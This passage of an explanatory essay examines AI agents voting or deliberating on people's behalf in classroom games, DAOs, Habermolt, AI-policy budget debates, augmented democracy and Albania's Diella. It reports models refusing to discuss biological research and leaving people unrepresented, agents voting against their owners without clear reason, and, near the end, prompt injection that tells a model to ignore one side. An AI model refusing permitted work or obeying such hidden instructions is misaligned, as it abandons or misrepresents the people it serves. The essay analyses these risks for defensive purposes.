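Another agent voted against its student's wishes on all three proposals and gave no clear reason. This could have happened by chance rather than because the agent malfunctioned. An agent that is right 62% of the time gets all three votes wrong about 5.5% of the time (0.38³), so it would be normal for one or two agents in a class of thirty to do this. A third agent switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. The student suspected that she had told it what she believed but not how strongly.

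Many agents paid others that were already voting their way. If a proposal leads by 18 votes to 12, paying one of the 18 does not change the count. The payment could still make sense if a rival might buy that vote, because an accepted deal was binding. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder showed in a 1996 model of vote buying that buying a larger majority than needed can be cheaper than defending a narrow one. Hall saw no sign that the agents were reasoning this way. The tokens had no value outside the game, so the agents had little reason to spend them carefully.

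### An agent that agrees with the result

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which manages shared money or software through its members' votes, could use AI voters more easily than a parliament could. Members usually have votes in proportion to the digital tokens they own, and programs on a blockchain (a public ledger kept by many computers) can carry out the decisions automatically. Turnout is often below 10%.

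*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested a GPT-4o-mini agent on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs. The agent read the proposal, the forum discussion, the votes so far and the results of similar proposals, then chose the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter.

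An agent that always votes yes might score nearly as well as DAO-AI, but Capponi and colleagues do not report how many proposals passed. They divide the two-option proposals into 2,553 labelled as a change and 398 labelled as no change. If the labels describe the results, about 87% of these proposals passed, and an agent that always voted yes would have matched that share of results, compared with 94% for DAO-AI. But according to a note, the label refers to what the proposal asks for, in which case the pass rate cannot be calculated from these figures.

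Most of the votes were easy to predict because the winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. On the 156 proposals where the winning option received 60% or less, the agent matched the result only 54% of the time. On the 118 of these with two options, it matched the result 58% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

The agent still matched 91.7% of results when it saw neither the votes so far nor the discussion, so seeing the votes was not the main reason for its high overall score. However, GPT-4o-mini might have learned some of the results in training.

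The comparison with human voters is also misleading. A member who votes against a popular proposal may be defending their own interests, so their vote isn't a mistake just because it loses. Capponi and colleagues suggest that the agent could represent the average voter, but no member had told it their views. An agent that always sided with the majority would be useless to the minority, who most need someone to speak for them.

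Few DAOs seem to rely on such agents yet. In a version of *Web3 × AI Agents* with data up to September 2026, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that AI agents in blockchain governance are still mostly at the planning stage.

### From mediator to representative

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses AI to mediate between people who speak for themselves. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. Members then criticise the leading draft, and the first model revises it. In a large British study, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, as Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) note in *HABERMOLT*.

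Members can correct the machine by criticising its draft, but they have to be there to do so. Habermolt, the public website that Low and colleagues built, removes this requirement:

1. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views.
2. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those on which it judges that it knows enough about the user.
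3. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the statements proposed for the whole group, and may add one.
4. The site combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the strength of the majorities to break the cycle.

Users can edit the memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. A weekly email shows them the recent action that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

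Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. Low and colleagues report no survey of users, so it is unclear whether the others were satisfied or never looked. When a user corrects the agent's memory, the change affects only future opinions. The user has to find and fix earlier ones individually, which becomes more work as the agent does more for its user.

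There is some reason to think users should have looked. When agents wrote from memory, their opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means that a language model represents two texts identically. After an interview on the specific topic, the average was 0.649, based on only 33 opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. The model's usual answer may have replaced the user's, much as it did with the Korean personas.

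Under the counting rule, the site also fills in votes for each new statement by placing it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. But the agents seem not to have reconsidered, since each had only one ranking per discussion. A late statement that every user would have liked best could therefore lose to an earlier one that most agents had ranked near the top.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of writing the group's statement, using two language models as judges. The models judged that the site's own method best represented the agents' opinions, and that a single model told to be specific wrote the most practical statements. Because the judges were language models, the comparison does not show whether users would have recognised their own views.

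### What people thought of their representatives

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, such as limits on government surveillance. Each person tried three procedures, in random order and on different topics.

| Procedure | What the person did | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
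|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Representative | Gave an interview, after which an agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, after which one model wrote the budget | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, as measured by a separate questionnaire. They closed 53% of it (0.8 of 1.5 points) on the scale in the table, and about 40% in ratings given during the procedures. People rated representatives and direct discussion as about equally fair.

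Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. But the study describes no way for them to correct it once the debate had begun, and some felt this loss of control. One wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Participants were evenly split on whether they would rather have an agent or talk with other people. They had to imagine talking with other people, because the study included no discussion among humans.

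People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion, and by 13.9 points when an agent represented them. People therefore seem to reconsider almost as much when an agent speaks for them. But no group answered twice without a discussion or a representative, so some of both changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

In a separate experiment with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 debates to find out which instructions gave an agent more influence. They measured influence by adding up the differences between a person's preferred budget and the group's, halving the total and subtracting it from 100. If a person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities and the group gives each 25, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80.

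Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures, and when they spoke later in a round. Agents on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, so a person's influence could depend on which company's model they used. Another 53 debates were dropped because models refused to discuss biological research. In a real consultation, such a refusal would leave a person unrepresented.

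The researchers switched to budgets because open-ended debates produced too little disagreement. It is easier to agree on a general statement than on who gets less money. In 1,000 earlier debates about rules for groups of AI agents, the simulated participants always agreed at the first opportunity.

### Predicting votes that people have not cast

Augmented democracy, which César Hidalgo introduced as an idea in 2018, would give every citizen a software agent so that people could take part in many more decisions. Voters now choose between parties that each offer a bundle of policies, but an agent could support the left's energy policy and the right's tax policy if its owner preferred that combination.

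Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), tested whether language models could predict people's policy preferences. During Brazil's 2022 election, 267 volunteers on a website made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political orientation.

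The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 77% of the time. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than assuming that each person prefers the policies of the candidate on their side. They could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, where that assumption gives no answer. But some policies are popular with nearly everyone, so a stronger baseline would always pick the policy that more of the first group had preferred. Gudiño and colleagues do not report that comparison.

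All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a university education than for those without. The volunteers had given their answers for an earlier study, so they could not correct the predictions or comment on them. The only information the agents had about the political views of the people in the test was their general orientation. An agent that had interviewed the person it represented might be more accurate, although the Stanford result suggests that an interview does not guarantee accuracy.

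The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The views of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained around 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. This is a good result for a cheap survey, but it does not show that the agents could vote on behalf of individuals.

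Later work extends the idea to parties. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built agents for Swiss lawmakers from their parliamentary records and had agents from the same party deliberate. The experiment tested whether the results covered more of the party's internal views than its official statements did.

### Albania's virtual minister

The best-known AI system with a government title is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented as a minister in September 2025. It began as an assistant on the state's website for public services (Fortune, 2025). Rama promised it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

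Diella holds no formal power. The president's decree left it out of the cabinet and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", according to DW. Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to strike down this wording, but the court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the ruling in full.

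The court held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. It found that the decrees could affect the prime minister's own duties but created no new powers or structures. It also found that Diella, the government's virtual minister, was not a constitutional office-holder whose appointment it could review. The government won the case because Diella is not legally a minister. The court did not endorse the project, because it decided that it could not review the decrees on any of the grounds raised.

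Diella does not seem to be awarding contracts yet. The economy minister aims to bring AI into public procurement by the autumn of next year, according to the government's Media and Information Agency in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Even an incorruptible program would not help much if the people who control it could be corrupted, and prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

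Software can make some official decisions without holding office. German law has allowed tax offices to issue fully automated assessments since 2017. The tax office remains responsible for them, and a taxpayer can object. Issuing an assessment is a much narrower power than voting on what the tax law should be.

### Time and turnout

The main argument for delegation is that people lack the time to take part in most decisions that affect them. A resident might have a view on the local bus timetable but no free evening for the meeting. An agent could attend a hundred such meetings, and could also help with subjects that take a long time to learn.

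An agent saves time only if its owner does not have to check everything it does. An agent that voted on 200 questions a year with the Stanford agents' accuracy would get 76 wrong, and the owner would not know which. It could instead prepare a ballot and explain the difficult choices, and the owner could then approve it. That would take longer than full delegation but much less time than filling in the ballot without help. Judging by how Habermolt's editing tools went unused, some people would still approve the ballot without reading it.

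Letting agents vote for people could also raise turnout, which matters because those who vote may differ from those who don't. If only 5% of a DAO's members vote, a few members with large holdings can decide what happens to everyone's money. But an agent's ballot is partly a guess about what the person it represents wants. Official turnout could reach 100% even if fewer people than before thought about the question. An organisation that uses agents should therefore report separately how many ballots people cast or approved themselves.

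### Consent and accountability

A person can consent to having an agent without consenting to each of its votes. Supporters of delegation can reply that this is also true of elected politicians, who often vote on questions that nobody raised in the campaign. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment as well as his effort.

But Burke's voters could choose someone whose judgment they trusted, and could remove him. A delegate agent's judgment comes largely from a company's model, which the agent's owner did not choose for its politics and which may change with an update. A reasonable limit would be to let an agent vote only on subjects its owner has discussed with it, and to have it abstain or ask the owner about anything else. People who never agreed to use agents also need a say in whether agents' votes can bind them.

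An agent that casts a harmful vote cannot lose its job or feel ashamed, so the usual response is to make a person or organisation answerable, as the Albanian decree did with Rama, and to keep a record of what the agent did. But students at Stanford could read their agents' reasoning and still not discover why some had voted against them. The reasons an agent gives may also be inaccurate, as the order effects in the Zurich experiment showed.

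Records create another problem in secret ballots. A person who sells their vote can normally still vote as they like, because the buyer cannot check. If an agent keeps a record that its owner can show to others, a buyer or an abusive employer can demand to see it. Public bodies could hide individual votes from everyone, including the owner, but then the owner could not correct the agent. Delegation is therefore easier to justify in consultations and other open votes than in elections.

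### Shared bias and manipulation

Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, and their many ballots then count as only a few independent votes. Suppose 10,000 people can vote on a proposal. 1,000 of them vote themselves, and 550 of those support it. The other 9,000 use agents, and 40% of these people support it. The table shows two sets of agents, each right 62% of the time.

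| | Supporters' ballots correct | Opponents' ballots correct | Total in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes in person | – | – | 41.5% | Fails |
| Agents with even errors | 62% | 62% | 48.3% | Fails |
| Agents that lean towards yes | 80% | 50% | 61.3% | Passes |

Errors that are equally likely in either direction make the vote closer but leave the result right. If the errors lean towards yes, the proposal passes easily although most people oppose it. To judge whether agents are safe to use in a large vote, an organiser therefore needs to know which side their errors favour as well as how accurate they are.

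Supporters might reply that human voters share biases too. Using different companies' models may reduce the agents' shared bias less than expected. Habermolt's externally hosted agents, which probably used a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as those of the site's own agents. It would be more reliable to test agents on questions their owners have already answered, and to compare errors across political and social groups, than to assume that a variety of models will remove the bias.

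Manipulation is harder to prevent, since a person can gain influence just by telling their agent to write more and cooperate less. In Anthis and colleagues' study, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this. Another method is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a model in ordinary text. For example, someone submitting an opinion to a debate could include an instruction for the model writing the final statement to ignore the other side. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on AI-written consensus statements and found that reasoning models are more resistant.

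Finding one sentence that misleads a million copies of a model takes less work than persuading a million voters. Organisers can limit the length of messages, randomise the speaking order and check texts for hidden instructions. They could also give everyone the same model, so that wealthier people could not buy a better negotiator. But that would make shared errors more likely, so organisers may have to choose between agents that are equally capable and agents that make mistakes independently.
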